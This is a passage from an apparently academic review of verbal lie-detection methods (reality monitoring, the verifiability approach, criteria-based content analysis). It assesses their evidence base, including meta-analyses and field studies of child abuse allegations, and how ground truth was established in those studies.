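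In the same calculation, the result for time information stays well above zero, while those for sensory information and reconstructability are only just above it. The figures for sensory information need checking, because the review gives an average of 0.359 with a confidence interval of 0.061 to 0.239. The average falls outside the interval, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

The results for cognitive operations also depend on the speaker's age and the scoring method. Adults mentioned more thinking in imagined accounts, as the theory predicts, but children mentioned more in real ones. Imagined accounts scored higher when researchers counted examples (d = −0.20), but real accounts scored higher when they used rating scales (d = 0.42). Subtracting cognitive operations from the total could therefore penalise honest speakers, especially children.

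A shorter list of criteria may work better. The total score on the four criteria that Vrij and colleagues use had an effect size of d = 0.80, compared with 0.46 for the full eight, but the figure for the four comes from just two studies. Gancedo and colleagues suggest that weak criteria such as feelings only add noise.

In some of the studies, the "real" event was a video. Sensory and contextual details distinguished imagined accounts from accounts of videos at least as well as from accounts of lived events. This is a serious problem for a court, which needs to know whether a witness went through the event, not just whether they perceived it somewhere. Gancedo and colleagues conclude that RM is not fit for forensic use.

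In *The detection of deception with the reality monitoring approach*, Masip, Sporer and colleagues (2005) had already found that few individual criteria worked consistently. They were more hopeful about the approach as a whole, which was more accurate than chance and about as accurate as CBCA. They suggested that some of the contradictions arose because researchers defined and applied the criteria differently. The later finding that the direction of the effect for cognitive operations depends on the scoring method supports this explanation.

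Loconte and colleagues cite an average accuracy of 69% from earlier studies of RM. A single score would need an effect size of d = 1.0 to reach that accuracy, nearly twice the pooled estimate. Part of the gap may come from studies that fitted the weight of each criterion to the same statements they then classified, which overstates accuracy.

### Letting a computer count

Some criteria are easy to automate. A program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) calculates the percentage of words in a text that relate to time, space, the senses, feelings or thinking. Its dictionary covers words such as "then" but not names such as "Ibiza", so Loconte and colleagues combined it with software that finds places and dates. They left out clarity, reconstructability and realism, which have no matching word lists.

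Researchers tested the reality monitoring (RM) criteria on 62 interviews about holidays, 30 of them invented. After learning the criteria from a video lesson, 36 psychology students and practitioners judged the transcripts. They were right 59% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance or than untrained readers. The researchers then trained statistical models to combine either the judges' ratings or a computer's counts. The best model reached 58% with the ratings and 57% with the counts. If the judges had scored the criteria well but combined them badly, the models should have done better, so the criteria probably did little to distinguish real holidays from invented ones in these interviews. Adding measures of length and complexity raised the best result to 69%, although 62 interviews are too few for precise estimates.

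Length can also make RM look more accurate than it is, because a longer account has room for more details of every kind. In *The Role of Account Length in Detecting Deception* (2015), a study of 42 autobiographical statements, the RM criteria separated true from false accounts only when the researchers did not adjust for word count.

A much larger collection allows a closer test of the original theory. Sap, Horvitz and colleagues, in *Recollection versus Imagination*, introduced Hippocorpus, a set of short diary-like stories by online workers. *Imagined versus Remembered Stories* (2022) describes how the team collected the 6,854 stories in three stages:

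- *Recalled.* Workers wrote about something that had happened to them and added a short summary.
- *Imagined.* Workers received one of these summaries and made up a story to fit it.
- *Retold.* After three to six months, workers from the first stage received their own summary and told their story again.

The team used a language model to measure how closely each sentence followed from the ones before it. Imagined stories flowed more smoothly than recalled ones, which fits the CBCA idea that people who make up a story tell it in order. Recalled stories became smoother when people retold them months later, so the difference may be smaller when a witness has told a true story many times.

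*Computational Lens on Cognition*, another version of the 2022 paper, reports that the real stories had more concrete words and more words about time and space, as Johnson and Raye would predict. Minor factual events were also more common in the real stories, but the share of major ones was similar in both. This may be because the people who wrote the imagined stories were given summaries of the main events and had to make up the rest.

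The real stories also had more words about thinking, the opposite of what the theory predicts. *Are you for real?* (2018) found the same reversal when people lied about their identity. This may be partly because the word lists count a thought during an event in the same way as the mental work of inventing an event. In any case, there is little reason to treat such words as a sign of lying.

The people who wrote the Hippocorpus stories were not trying to deceive anyone, so the collection shows how remembered stories differ from openly invented ones. Lies may follow a different pattern.

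### When the lie is a real memory

The woman on the train has locked her door hundreds of times. If she forgot this morning and her insurer later asks about it, she can lie by describing yesterday's sticking key and cold handle. RM should fail here because every detail comes from something she perceived rather than imagined. The people who invented a holiday for Loconte and colleagues' study could likewise have borrowed details from holidays they had taken.

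Galit Nahari's *Reality Monitoring in the Forensic Context* (2018) shows that lies contain a good deal of truth. She checked the details that suspects gave immediately, after two weeks or on both occasions. Truth-tellers gave only true details, while liars mixed true and false ones. After two weeks, both groups gave fewer true details, and the liars made up for this with false ones. It was still possible to tell truths from lies, but how well depended on when and how often the suspects spoke.

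A defender of RM can reply that liars may give fewer details for reasons unrelated to memory, such as the effort and caution that Köhnken described. The woman might leave out the sticking key in case the insurer sends someone to try the lock. Her statement would then have as little detail as an imagined one, even though her memory is detailed.

If this reply is right, the criteria can still detect lies, but the theory behind them no longer explains why. If liars give thin accounts out of caution, the cues depend on what they think is safe to say, and a liar who believes that detail sounds honest will provide plenty. Researchers could test the two explanations by asking some liars to invent an event and others to move a real one to a different day. RM should catch only the inventors if it works because of memory, but both groups if it works because of caution.

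## Do liars avoid details that can be checked?

Liars may say less out of caution, even when they remember everything and have nothing to invent. Vrij and colleagues describe an experiment in which honest and lying participants went on the same mission, but the liars had to lie only about why they had gone. The interviewer asked only what they had done, not why. The liars could have described the whole mission truthfully, yet they gave fewer details than the honest participants. The verifiability approach (VA), which Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher introduced in 2014, relies on this caution and focuses on the details a liar has most reason to leave out.

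### The liar's dilemma

Nahari and Nisin (2019), in *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars*, explain that liars want to provide a lot of detail because people take it as a sign of honesty, but that an investigator could check any false detail and expose the lie. One solution is to provide plenty of details that nobody can check. Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021), in *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, give an example of a vivid story that an investigator could not check: someone in a park is startled by a rabbit and drops their last cigarette on the wet grass.

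This argument assumes only that the speaker knows the account is false and expects someone to investigate, not that memories of real and imagined events differ. VA should therefore not detect a sincere false memory, because a witness who believes the account has no reason to avoid naming other people who were there.

### Scoring two alibis

As in reality monitoring (RM), the coder first marks perceptions, actions, places and times, and then decides whether an investigator could check each one. Under Verschuere and colleagues' rules, a detail is verifiable if it belongs to an activity that meets at least one of these conditions:

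- The speaker did it with a named or identifiable person.
- A named or identifiable person witnessed it.
- It left a document or recording, or the speaker believes that a security camera may have captured it.

A person in a statement can count as identifiable without being named. In a practice statement, a man described ordering a sandwich at a campus cafeteria. The coders counted the person at the counter as identifiable because an investigator who knew the place and time could find out who had been working there.

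Suppose a laptop disappears from an office between six and half past seven one evening, and two colleagues say where they were.

> "At six I took the tram. My neighbour Mrs Osei sat opposite me with a fern on her lap. I bought soup at the station kiosk, paid by card and ate it on my balcony."

> "I walked along the river for an hour. It was cold and the path smelled of wet leaves. A grey heron stood on one leg on the far bank. At seven I phoned my brother."

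| | Tram alibi | River alibi |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable details | At six; took the tram; Mrs Osei; opposite me; a fern; on her lap; bought soup; at the kiosk; paid by card | At seven; phoned my brother |
| Unverifiable details | Ate the soup; on my balcony | Walked; along the river; for an hour; cold; smell of wet leaves; a heron; grey; on one leg; on the far bank |
| Count of verifiable details | 9 | 2 |
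| Ratio (verifiable ÷ all details) | 9/11 = 0.82 | 2/11 = 0.18 |

Both alibis contain eleven details, so an analyst who only counted details would score them equally. The tram alibi does better on both VA scores, although nobody has yet spoken to Mrs Osei or the bank. The second colleague may be telling the truth and have fewer checkable details because they like walking alone.

The ratio is meant to make talkative and quiet people easier to compare. Early studies divided the verifiable details by the unverifiable ones, which can give extreme results when a statement has very few unverifiable details. In Verschuere and colleagues' experiment, one honest participant scored 43 on this version, while the honest group's average was 1.72. Dividing the verifiable details by all details keeps the ratio between 0 and 1.

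Nahari and Nisin suggest that liars may also avoid being checked in subtler ways. An investigator can check a sight or a sound only if the speaker says when and where it occurred, so liars may prefer to mention seeing a heron than to name a street. When they mention another person, they may say "a friend" instead of giving a name, which gives them time to decide who the friend was.

### Telling people that someone may check

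Honest people may not realise that a receipt or a neighbour's name would help them. Under the information protocol, the interviewer tells all interviewees before they give their account that investigators may check the details, and asks them to include checkable ones. Honest people should then add some. Liars must either ignore the request or provide information that could expose them, so the gap in checkable details between the two groups should widen.

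Ribatti, Lanciano and Curci (2026) tested this with 410 people in Italy in *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach*. Everyone wrote an email asking a doctor for a sick note for COVID-19. Half reported having had the infection, and the other half made up their illness. About half of each group received the information protocol first. The last column below is the average total number of details minus the average number of verifiable details.

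| Group | Verifiable details | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, not informed | 4.66 | 14.36 |
| Honest, informed | 10.96 | 14.37 |
| Pretending, not informed | 2.37 | 6.69 |
| Pretending, informed | 2.32 | 12.62 |

Informed participants gave about six more details than uninformed ones, whether they were honest or pretending. The extra details were almost all verifiable in the honest group and all unverifiable in the pretending group, as the liar's dilemma predicts.

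The size of the effect is harder to believe. The two informed groups' averages for verifiable details were about four standard deviations apart, far more than in other VA studies. The researchers recruited the first 200 participants from their own acquaintances, did not verify who had been ill and offered no reward for a convincing account. Someone trying to obtain real sick pay might try harder to include details that can be checked, such as the name of a pharmacy.

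Some pretenders do invent checkable details. Ribatti and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Irena Boskovic's team in which informed pretenders wrote longer statements than honest participants because they added false details that could be checked. This makes sense for a liar who doubts that anyone will check.

### How large is the difference?

Two meta-analyses found that honest speakers give more verifiable details than liars, with similar average effects. *The Verifiability Approach* (Palena, Caso and colleagues, 2021) pooled 20 comparisons with 1,532 people and found an effect of g = 0.42 for the number of verifiable details and g = 0.49 for the ratio. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2020) reports d = 0.49 for both scores, based on 28 comparisons for the count and 26 for the ratio.

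By the earlier conversion, an effect of d = 0.49 limits accuracy to 60% with equal numbers of honest and lying speakers. Vrij and colleagues report a larger effect of g = 0.80 when interviewers use the information protocol, which would raise the limit to about 66%.

Neither meta-analysis found a difference between liars and honest people in unverifiable details, so the difference between the groups seems to come mainly from the verifiable details that liars leave out. Nahari has since suggested comparing the verifiable and unverifiable details within the same liar's statement. Verschuere and colleagues found that liars gave more unverifiable than verifiable details, but so did honest people. This is unsurprising, since a detail has to meet extra conditions to count as verifiable.

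The 2020 meta-analysis also found a much larger effect for alibis and a smaller one when participants had an incentive to appear credible. The alibi result makes sense because an honest suspect was somewhere else and may be able to point to people or records there. The incentive result is more worrying because real suspects usually have far more reason to appear credible than students competing for a small prize.

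The agreement between the two reviews is weaker evidence than it seems, because they drew on a small body of research. Verschuere and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 13 published reports, all written or co-written by Nahari, Vrij or Fisher. Effects in individual studies ranged from d = −0.03 for feigned post-traumatic stress to d = 1.22 for insurance claims.

Verschuere's team therefore repeated one of the most successful experiments after publishing their plan. In Amsterdam, 34 participants stole and copied a statistics exam, while 38 others spent 15 minutes on their usual campus activities. All 72 then wrote an alibi after hearing that they were suspects and that the interviewer would check their details. A convincing alibi earned a place in a draw for €35.

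In a replication, honest participants gave an average of 7.18 verifiable details and liars 3.76 (d = 0.50, 95% interval 0.02 to 0.98). The effect was in the predicted direction but less than half as large as in the original experiment (d = 1.14). The honest participants had only half as long as those in the original study, so they may have had fewer checkable things to report. Only 46% of the participants thought anyone was likely to check their details, which may also have weakened the effect, because liars who don't expect a check have no reason to avoid checkable details.

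A more serious problem is that counting all the details worked better. The total separated the groups with d = 0.80 in Amsterdam and d = 1.56 in the original experiment. Verschuere and colleagues conclude that no one has yet shown that VA's second coding step adds anything. The ratio might have helped by allowing for how much people say, but it didn't reliably separate the groups in Amsterdam. The best remaining reason to ask for checkable details is that an investigator can follow them up.

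### Complications, common knowledge and excuses

When there is nothing to check, an analyst can look for other signs that someone is keeping a story simple. Vrij's team developed three such cues and brought the results together in Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021), *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity*:

- *Complications* make an event less straightforward, such as missing a friend at first because he was waiting at a different entrance. Unlike the "unexpected complications" in criteria-based content analysis (CBCA), they can be planned, so a stop in another town on the way to a holiday counts.
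- *Common-knowledge details* are things people could say without having been there, such as "We spent a couple of hours at the National Museum."
- *Self-handicapping strategies* are excuses for not giving information, such as saying that there is little to tell about a bungee jump because it was over so quickly.

In people's first accounts, honest speakers included more complications (d = 0.58) and more details in total (d = 0.45), while liars included more common-knowledge details (d = −0.40) and self-handicapping strategies (d = −0.37). When people told the story again and coders counted only new information, the difference in complications was only slightly smaller (d = 0.51), but the difference in total details fell to d = 0.28.

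Interviewers can't count every detail as they listen. The team hopes they will be able to count these cues instead, but nobody has yet shown that they can. Having cues to lying as well as to honesty could also help with individual cases, since there is no agreed number of details that an honest person should give. However, the two kinds of cue can be hard to tell apart. Under CBCA, saying "I can't remember which restaurants we went to" counts in the speaker's favour. If the speaker adds "because it was three months ago", the sentence becomes a self-handicapping strategy and counts against them.

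All the studies came from Vrij's laboratory, and most concerned trips or memorable events. Their results were unusually consistent for deception research. The cues could be reliable, but the results could also agree because the studies used similar tasks and coded statements the same way, so researchers elsewhere need to test the cues.

### When every word is true

Someone can lie by leaving out the fact that matters. If the colleague on the tram stopped at the office to take the laptop before leaving, every detail in the alibi could still be true, and Mrs Osei would confirm the part she saw. VA would give this lie of omission a high score. An investigator with security footage from the office might notice the gap, but one without such evidence can analyse only the truthful part of the account.

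Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Indicators of Omission Lies*, tested whether the truthful parts of an account differ between honest people and liars who leave things out. They sent 145 participants to follow a man through a town as he collected a package from one person in a shopping centre and handed it to another in a park. Afterwards, some participants described everything, some left out the meeting in the park, and some left out both meetings and the visit to the shopping centre. The researchers compared only the parts that all three groups could describe truthfully.

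Honest participants gave an average of 0.74 common-knowledge details in those parts, compared with 2.17 for those who left out one meeting and 2.67 for those who left out more. Both differences from the honest group were large (d = 1.12 and d = 1.30). None of the other five cues reliably separated honest people from liars across those parts as a whole, including complications, which had looked promising in earlier experiments.

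The result depends on a difference of one or two phrases per interview, and coders had to judge which phrases counted. They counted, for example, a remark that the man walked in the direction of Victoria Park, which an honest observer could easily make.

The researchers had expected liars to report trying harder to keep their stories simple, but the liars didn't. The researchers suggest that liars were more concerned with their demeanour. Their figures give this little support, since 22% of honest participants said they had paid attention to their body language, compared with 15% and 25% in the two lying groups. The cue may still be useful, but nobody has yet explained why it works. How much the liars left out seemed to matter little, as in the team's previous experiment (Vrij, Leal and colleagues, 2025, *Omission Lies*).

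### Different coders and missing records

*A short guide to aid in deception detection*, from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, explains how interviewers can use the verifiability approach (VA) to obtain checkable details and help judge an account by how many it contains. But most of the evidence comes from experiments, and Palena and colleagues call for more replications and field studies. A student told by a researcher to steal an exam has little to fear if their story is checked, while a real suspect might be much more careful or persuade a friend to confirm a false alibi.

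Scores also depend on what researchers count. *Applying the Verifiability Approach After a Delay*, a study in which people gave their accounts a week later, distinguishes verifiable details from the sources that could confirm them. The tram alibi has nine verifiable details but only two sources, Mrs Osei and the card payment. The river alibi has two verifiable details and one or two sources, depending on whether the brother and the phone record count separately. A coder who counts sources can therefore find little difference between alibis that differ widely in verifiable details.

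Many true events leave nothing to check. Brennen and Magnussen contrast a suspect who says she was on the number 25 bus with one who says she was alone in her kitchen. Symptoms such as tiredness and pain also leave no record, although a visit to a doctor or pharmacy may. People who live alone or rarely see a doctor could therefore score badly even when they tell the truth.

The Verifiability Approach (VA) may be least useful when an accusation concerns something that happened in private, as child sexual abuse usually does. A child may be able to say who else was in the house and when they left, but a guilty adult can often give the same checkable details while denying the abuse.

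## How do field studies establish which statements were true?

Researchers who test statement analysis on real cases must first work out which statements were true, as the court had to. In a laboratory they can decide who lies, but in an archival field study they take statements from police or court files and use the other evidence in each file to sort them into probably true and probably false. That evidence is often scarce, which is why courts ask experts about the statement.

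### What each kind of evidence can establish

Suppose a nine-year-old girl says that her uncle abused her at his house on a Saturday in June, and he denies it. If the police find a video of the abuse, there is little doubt about what happened or who did it. If a camera instead shows the uncle at an airport that Saturday, the abuse did not happen as the girl described it, although she may have given the wrong date for something that did happen.

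Medical findings are harder to interpret. Abuse often leaves no injury, so a normal examination proves little. An abnormal one may show sexual contact but not who was involved. In a study from Salt Lake City, seven of the thirteen allegations that researchers classed as doubtful had supporting medical evidence. The researchers had other reasons to doubt four of these seven, such as the child having had consensual sex with someone the same age, not the suspect.

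A witness can corroborate a child's statement only if their account is independent of it. The child's brother, for example, might have heard the story before giving his own account. Akehurst, Manton and Quandte (2011), in *Careful calculation or a leap of faith?*, therefore counted only witnesses and other victims whom the child did not know, though such people seldom see what happens in a private house.

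Confessions are more common, but innocent people sometimes confess. Police may press a suspect until he gives in, and where plea bargaining exists, he may admit something he did not do in return for a lighter sentence. Some researchers accept only confessions made before any bargaining, which addresses false confessions made for a lighter sentence but not those made under police pressure. Sporer and Masip (2024), in *A systematic review of the validity of Criteria-based Content Analysis*, add that a confession makes a guilty verdict much more likely. A confession and a guilty verdict together are therefore little more evidence than the confession alone.

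Verdicts are easy to find in a case file, but they are a poor guide to whether a statement was true. A court without other evidence has to decide largely on the child's statement, and an acquittal may mean only that it had doubts. Verdicts also change with legal practice. Fegert and colleagues report that, in cases with credibility reports in the German state of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, the share of defendants who were not convicted rose from 47% shortly before the 1999 BGH ruling to 83% shortly after it. The two sets of cases may have differed, but the share of false accusations is unlikely to have changed that much in about three years.

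Decisions not to prosecute have the same weakness. In an early field study of criteria-based content analysis (CBCA), Raskin and Esplin treated them as one sign that an allegation was doubtful, which the psychologists Wells and Loftus criticised. A prosecutor may drop a case because the child's account is thin, which would fill the doubtful group with thin accounts whether or not they were true. Roberts and Lamb (2010) reused some of these cases in *Reality-monitoring characteristics in confirmed and doubtful allegations of abuse* but required other grounds for doubt. One ground they accepted, a lack of medical evidence, is hardly stronger.

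If a girl withdraws her accusation, it may have been false, or her family may have put pressure on her. Researchers usually look for a detailed and plausible retraction. But that requires them to judge a statement's credibility from its content, which is the skill they are trying to test.

Some studies also use results from a polygraph, which records bodily reactions such as heart rate and sweating while the suspect answers questions. Innocent suspects can be nervous and guilty ones calm, so a study that relies on the polygraph is checking statement analysis against another disputed method.

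### When the statement decides its own label

A study is circular if the quality of a statement helps determine whether researchers label it true. In several field studies of CBCA, the experts who assessed the statements also decided which ones were true, often using some of the same criteria.

The resulting numbers can look impressive. In a German project, Steck and colleagues (2010) analysed 138 expert reports on alleged sexual abuse, which had judged 79 statements credible and 59 not credible. The statements judged credible met an average of 10.0 criteria and the others 2.5, a difference of g = 3.45. Using the nineteen criteria and a cut-off of six, a statistical model reproduced the experts' opinions in all but four cases (97%).

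The researchers wanted to know how experts use the criteria, so they did not try to establish which statements were true. The criteria matched the experts' opinions in 97% of cases, but if the experts were right only half the time, the criteria would have matched the truth in only about half. The criteria may not have led to the opinions, because an expert who already believed a witness might have noticed more of the criteria in the statement.

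Verdicts can create the same problem less visibly. Suppose there are 100 true and 100 false accusations, and half of each group includes a detailed statement, so detail is unrelated to truth. If courts convict in 80% of the cases with a detailed statement and 20% of those without one, they convict in 80 cases with detailed statements and 20 without, and acquit in 20 with and 80 without. A researcher who used the verdicts to decide which accusations were true would find detailed statements in 80% of the accusations counted as true and 20% of those counted as false. Detail would look like an excellent sign of truth, even though it predicts only what courts believe.

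### Five studies of children's allegations

Tascha Boychuk's 1991 dissertation compared 75 abuse allegations from Phoenix, Arizona, in three groups of 25. Every case in the strongest group had a confession, clearly abnormal medical findings and a criminal penalty. The middle group had confessions and penalties. The doubtful cases had no confession or medical evidence, the accused had passed a polygraph test, and both an expert and a court had concluded that abuse was unlikely. Boychuk combined the first two groups, so readers cannot tell whether the strongest cases differed more from the doubtful ones than the middle ones did. Two experienced raters scored the statements without knowing which group they belonged to.

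Lamb, Sternberg and colleagues (1997), in *Criterion-based content analysis*, tried harder to judge whether each allegation was true without relying on the child's statement. They consulted more than 20 lawyers, doctors, psychologists and other practitioners to develop rating scales for five types of evidence: medical findings, physical evidence, witnesses, the suspect's statements and anything else. People who had not seen the children's accounts then used these scales to rate 98 Israeli cases. To rate an allegation as unlikely, they needed evidence against it, not just a lack of support, and they could not use a medical examination as that evidence.

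Raters in the study by Lamb and colleagues judged 76 allegations likely, nine questionable and only 13 unlikely, and excluded another 14 that they could not judge. Of these 98 judgments, 44 rested on a single type of evidence. Likely accounts met an average of 6.74 of the fourteen criteria tested, and unlikely ones 4.85. The researchers noted that this difference was smaller than in earlier studies and advised caution about using CBCA in court.

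The averages for the separate categories raise another question:

| How likely the allegation was | Cases | Average number of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 53 | 7.13 |
| Quite likely | 23 | 5.83 |
| Questionable | 9 | 5.33 |
| Quite unlikely | 10 | 4.70 |
| Very unlikely | 3 | 5.33 |

The drop from "very likely" to "quite likely" is 1.30 criteria, compared with 0.98 from "quite likely" to the two unlikely groups combined. Some of the "quite likely" allegations may have been false. But detailed accounts also give the police more to follow up, so the quality of a statement can affect how much independent evidence they find. If a girl remembers a camera on a shelf, the police may find the recording that proves her case, which they might miss if she had been too frightened to notice the camera.

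In Salt Lake City, Craig and colleagues (1999) compared 35 confirmed allegations with 13 doubtful ones. In 34 of the confirmed cases, the accused had confessed before any plea bargaining. Most of the doubtful cases involved a retraction, a passed polygraph test or both. Interviewers had asked many direct questions, and 91% of what the children said contained none of the criteria. Confirmed accounts scored higher (g = 0.59), but the 95% confidence interval included zero (−0.05 to 1.23). The difference in scores between children aged 10 to 16 and younger children was nearly twice as large (g = 1.11).

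Roberts and Lamb later scored the same accounts on a reality monitoring (RM) scale from 0 to 31. Among children under nine, confirmed accounts averaged 13.9 and doubtful ones 9.7. Among older children, confirmed accounts averaged 19.9 and doubtful ones 23.0, although there were only five doubtful accounts. Older children may be better at making up a convincing story, or the doubtful accounts may have scored highly because some were mostly true. Some children in the doubtful group had later said that the sex was consensual or with somebody else, so they could have described a real experience in detail while accusing the wrong person.

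Akehurst and colleagues set stricter rules for cases from central England. They classified an accusation as true only if it met at least three of five conditions: medical evidence such as DNA, a video, an independent witness, a guilty verdict, or a confession before plea bargaining. A fabricated accusation had to meet three of four conditions: the event was impossible as described, it could not have happened at the stated time, the child had made a full and plausible retraction, or the accused had pleaded not guilty throughout. They excluded any case that also met a condition from the other list. Of 176 cases, 21 qualified as true and 10 as fabricated.

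These rules are a little less strict than they look. A confession and a guilty verdict usually go together, so a true case could qualify with those two and just one piece of stronger evidence. Chance could also affect the results a lot, because there were only ten fabricated accounts and each one changes a rater's accuracy on false statements by ten percentage points. One expert correctly judged 95% of the true accounts and 60% of the fabricated ones, while the other scored 81% and 80%. They disagreed about seven of the 31 statements.

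The total CBCA score alone classified 68% of the statements correctly, using a cut-off fitted to those same statements. Calling every statement true would also have been right 68% of the time, but the score was about equally accurate on true and fabricated accounts. The experts did better than the score, so they must have weighted the criteria differently or used other information.

Roma and colleagues (2011) began with 487 Italian cases and ended with 109. They selected them in several steps:

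- They excluded children with very low IQs or too little language, those who had already given several interviews, and short statements, among others. This left 158 convictions and 81 acquittals.
- They kept the 92 convictions with independent evidence, such as DNA, a tapped telephone call, a witness or an unretracted confession. None of the acquittals had such evidence.
- They removed cases in which interviewers had asked suggestive questions, leaving 81 convictions and 66 acquittals.
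- Three experts judged the remaining cases from the other evidence, without seeing the child's testimony or the verdict. The researchers kept only the 74 convictions and 59 acquittals on which the experts and the court agreed.
- They removed testimony that a judge had taken without a child expert. The final sample had 60 confirmed and 49 unconfirmed cases.

Sporer and Masip recalculated the effects in all five studies. The table shows the average effect of a single criterion and the effect of the total score.

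| Study | Confirmed / doubtful | Did a court's decision help define the doubtful group? | Average g per criterion | g for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boychuk | 50 / 25 | Yes | 0.86 | – |
| Lamb and colleagues | 76 / 13 | No | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Craig and colleagues | 35 / 13 | No | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Akehurst and colleagues | 21 / 10 | No | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| Roma and colleagues | 60 / 49 | Yes | 0.91 | 2.66 |

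### Why is the Italian effect so large?

If half the statements were true and half false, the Italian effect of g = 2.66 would allow an ideal cut-off to classify 91% of them correctly. The totals from Israel and England would allow about 66%. Courts would have much more reason to trust CBCA if the Italian figure were typical.

Age can explain only a little of the effect, although the confirmed group was older (9.2 years on average, compared with 7.8) and older children tend to meet more criteria. The groups' average ages differed by 0.40 standard deviations. In the Israeli study, age and the total score had a correlation of 0.40. If the relationship was similar in Italy, the age gap would produce a difference in total score of about 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 standard deviations. Even if the score depended entirely on age, the difference would be only 0.40. When Roma and colleagues adjusted for age,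 nine of the fourteen criteria still appeared more often in confirmed cases.

The selection of cases is a better explanation. Effect sizes are relative to the spread of scores, so excluding short statements and children with limited language can increase them by narrowing that spread. A three-point difference is an effect of 0.75 if the standard deviation is 4, but 1.5 if it is 2. Requiring the experts and the court to agree also removed the most ambiguous cases. Some of the increase may be real, because the criteria are more likely to appear in long free accounts given without suggestive questions.

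The acquittals are a more serious concern. By dropping the 66 convictions without independent evidence, the researchers removed cases that may have ended in conviction mainly because the child was convincing. They had no similar way to remove acquittals that happened mainly because the child was unconvincing. The three experts did not see the testimony, but without other evidence of abuse they had little reason to disagree with an acquittal. The unconfirmed group may therefore contain many true but thin statements.

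The other studies show the pattern that circular labels would produce. The average effect per criterion is about 0.9 in the two studies that used court decisions to define the doubtful group, between 0.3 and 0.4 in three that did not, and about 0.3 in a sixth study, from Geneva, which also did not use verdicts. However, six studies that differ in many other ways cannot settle the question.

A typing error made Boychuk's effect for one criterion, details characteristic of the offence, appear to be d = 1.94. Sporer and Masip recalculated it from the percentages in the dissertation and got 0.41. They think the error may have inflated the result for this criterion in a 2015 meta-analysis, which had only five studies of it.

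### Perjury as another source of known lies

Hans-Udo Bender (1987) avoided some of these problems by studying German perjury cases. In each, a friend, relative or colleague of a defendant had testified in the defendant's favour and later faced trial for lying. Evidence such as a log of car journeys, or the witness's own later confession, established more than half of the lies. Bender compared 42 perjured statements with 53 statements by witnesses who had contradicted them.

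A travel log doesn't depend on how detailed or convincing the testimony was, so it is a good way to identify a lie but a weaker way to identify the truth. If one witness falsely says that the defendant was at home, another who says he was at the bar could also be wrong. The two groups also differed in more than honesty. The liars were close to the defendant, who had persuaded more than half of them to lie, and the other witnesses may have had less at stake.

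Bender used older criteria that only partly match the CBCA list. The criteria closest to those on the list all appeared more often in the truthful statements, with effect sizes from 0.23 to 1.65. However, Bender seems to have scored the main set of statements alone and may have known how the cases ended. The results are encouraging for adult witnesses, but other researchers would need to repeat the study with raters who don't know the outcomes.

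### An audit of 36 field studies

Sporer and Masip searched more than 800 sources in English and German and found 36 field studies of CBCA. Two coders noted the evidence that each research team had used to establish the truth and checked for other serious problems. They judged 12 studies sound and two, including Bender's perjury study, acceptable with reservations. They excluded the other 22. The coders agreed well (weighted kappa = 0.86), and neither called a study sound that the other would have excluded.

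Unreliable labels were only one reason for exclusion. In some studies, raters had no training in CBCA or knew which statements were supposed to be true. Others used police notes instead of transcripts, or analysed what alleged abusers said about the charges instead of a description of the event. Raskin and Esplin's early study was also excluded. Earlier reviews had included some of these flawed studies and missed some of the sound ones.

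Of the 14 remaining studies, seven were archival and seven were field quasi-experiments, which compare people who lived through an event with people who pretend they did. Six of the archival studies concerned child sexual abuse, so the evidence from real accusations of this kind comes from just six sets of cases.

A study can be rated sound even if its labels are uncertain. Boychuk's and Roma's studies both received that rating, although court decisions helped define their doubtful groups. Sporer and Masip acknowledge that some uncertainty about the truth remains even in the studies they kept.

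### What strict selection costs

Stricter rules for including cases give more reliable labels but make the sample less like the cases experts assess. The English researchers kept 18% of their cases and the Italian researchers 22%. Many of the excluded cases had too little evidence to show what happened, and courts most need help with such cases.

Results from clear cases may not carry over to unclear ones. Researchers can most easily identify a false accusation when it includes a claim that is physically impossible or contradicted by camera footage. Careful liars avoid such claims, as the verifiability approach (VA) assumes, so they would rarely end up in the fabricated group. The liars in the study may therefore be clumsier than those an expert meets, which would make the criteria look more accurate than they are.

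Looser rules let researchers include more ordinary cases, but the "unconfirmed" group then contains some real abuse. If true accounts score one standard deviation higher than false ones and 30% of the unconfirmed accounts are true, the difference between the confirmed and unconfirmed averages shrinks to 0.7 standard deviations. The effect size is slightly smaller still, because mixing true and false accounts makes the unconfirmed group more varied. The mixture also makes experts look too trusting, because researchers count it as an error when an expert correctly believes a child whose case nobody could confirm.

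Sporer and Masip emphasise this problem and think it may have made the effects in archival studies too small. Fegert and colleagues emphasise circularity. They quote a warning by Oberlader's team, in a 2021 meta-analysis, that the results may be too large because the labels often depend on the quality of the statement. Both problems can affect the same study. In the Italian study, true accounts among the acquittals would reduce the effect if they were typical true accounts, but would increase it if the courts acquitted because the accounts were thin.

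Researchers could learn more by scoring statements soon after the first interview and following the cases for years. They could then compare the scores with evidence that the police found without help from the child's account, such as recordings seized in an unrelated investigation. Such evidence is rare, so they would need very many cases.

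## How accurate are the content criteria across studies?

Field studies have few cases, and it is uncertain which accounts are true, so researchers also pool results from laboratory experiments, where they know who lied. Across these pooled results, true accounts meet more of the nineteen criteria than invented ones. Estimates of the difference vary, partly because the researchers measured different things.

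### What the pooled studies found

In 2015, Amado, Arce and Fariña combined results from 20 publications on speakers aged 2 to 18. True accounts had higher total scores than false ones (d = 0.78), and higher scores on average for each of the nineteen criteria. But the effect for the total score was 0.56 in experiments and 2.71 in eight field studies, which Amado and colleagues translate into error rates of 36.5% for the experiments and 9.8% for the field studies.

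The field result is probably far too large. Amado and colleagues acknowledge doubts about whether the labels in these studies were independent of the statements. In the six studies of abuse allegations that passed the later audit of ground truth, the average effect for the total score is g = 1.08, which implies an accuracy of at most about 71%. That average depends heavily on the Italian study, since the mean effect across the other four studies that reported a total score is only g = 0.73.

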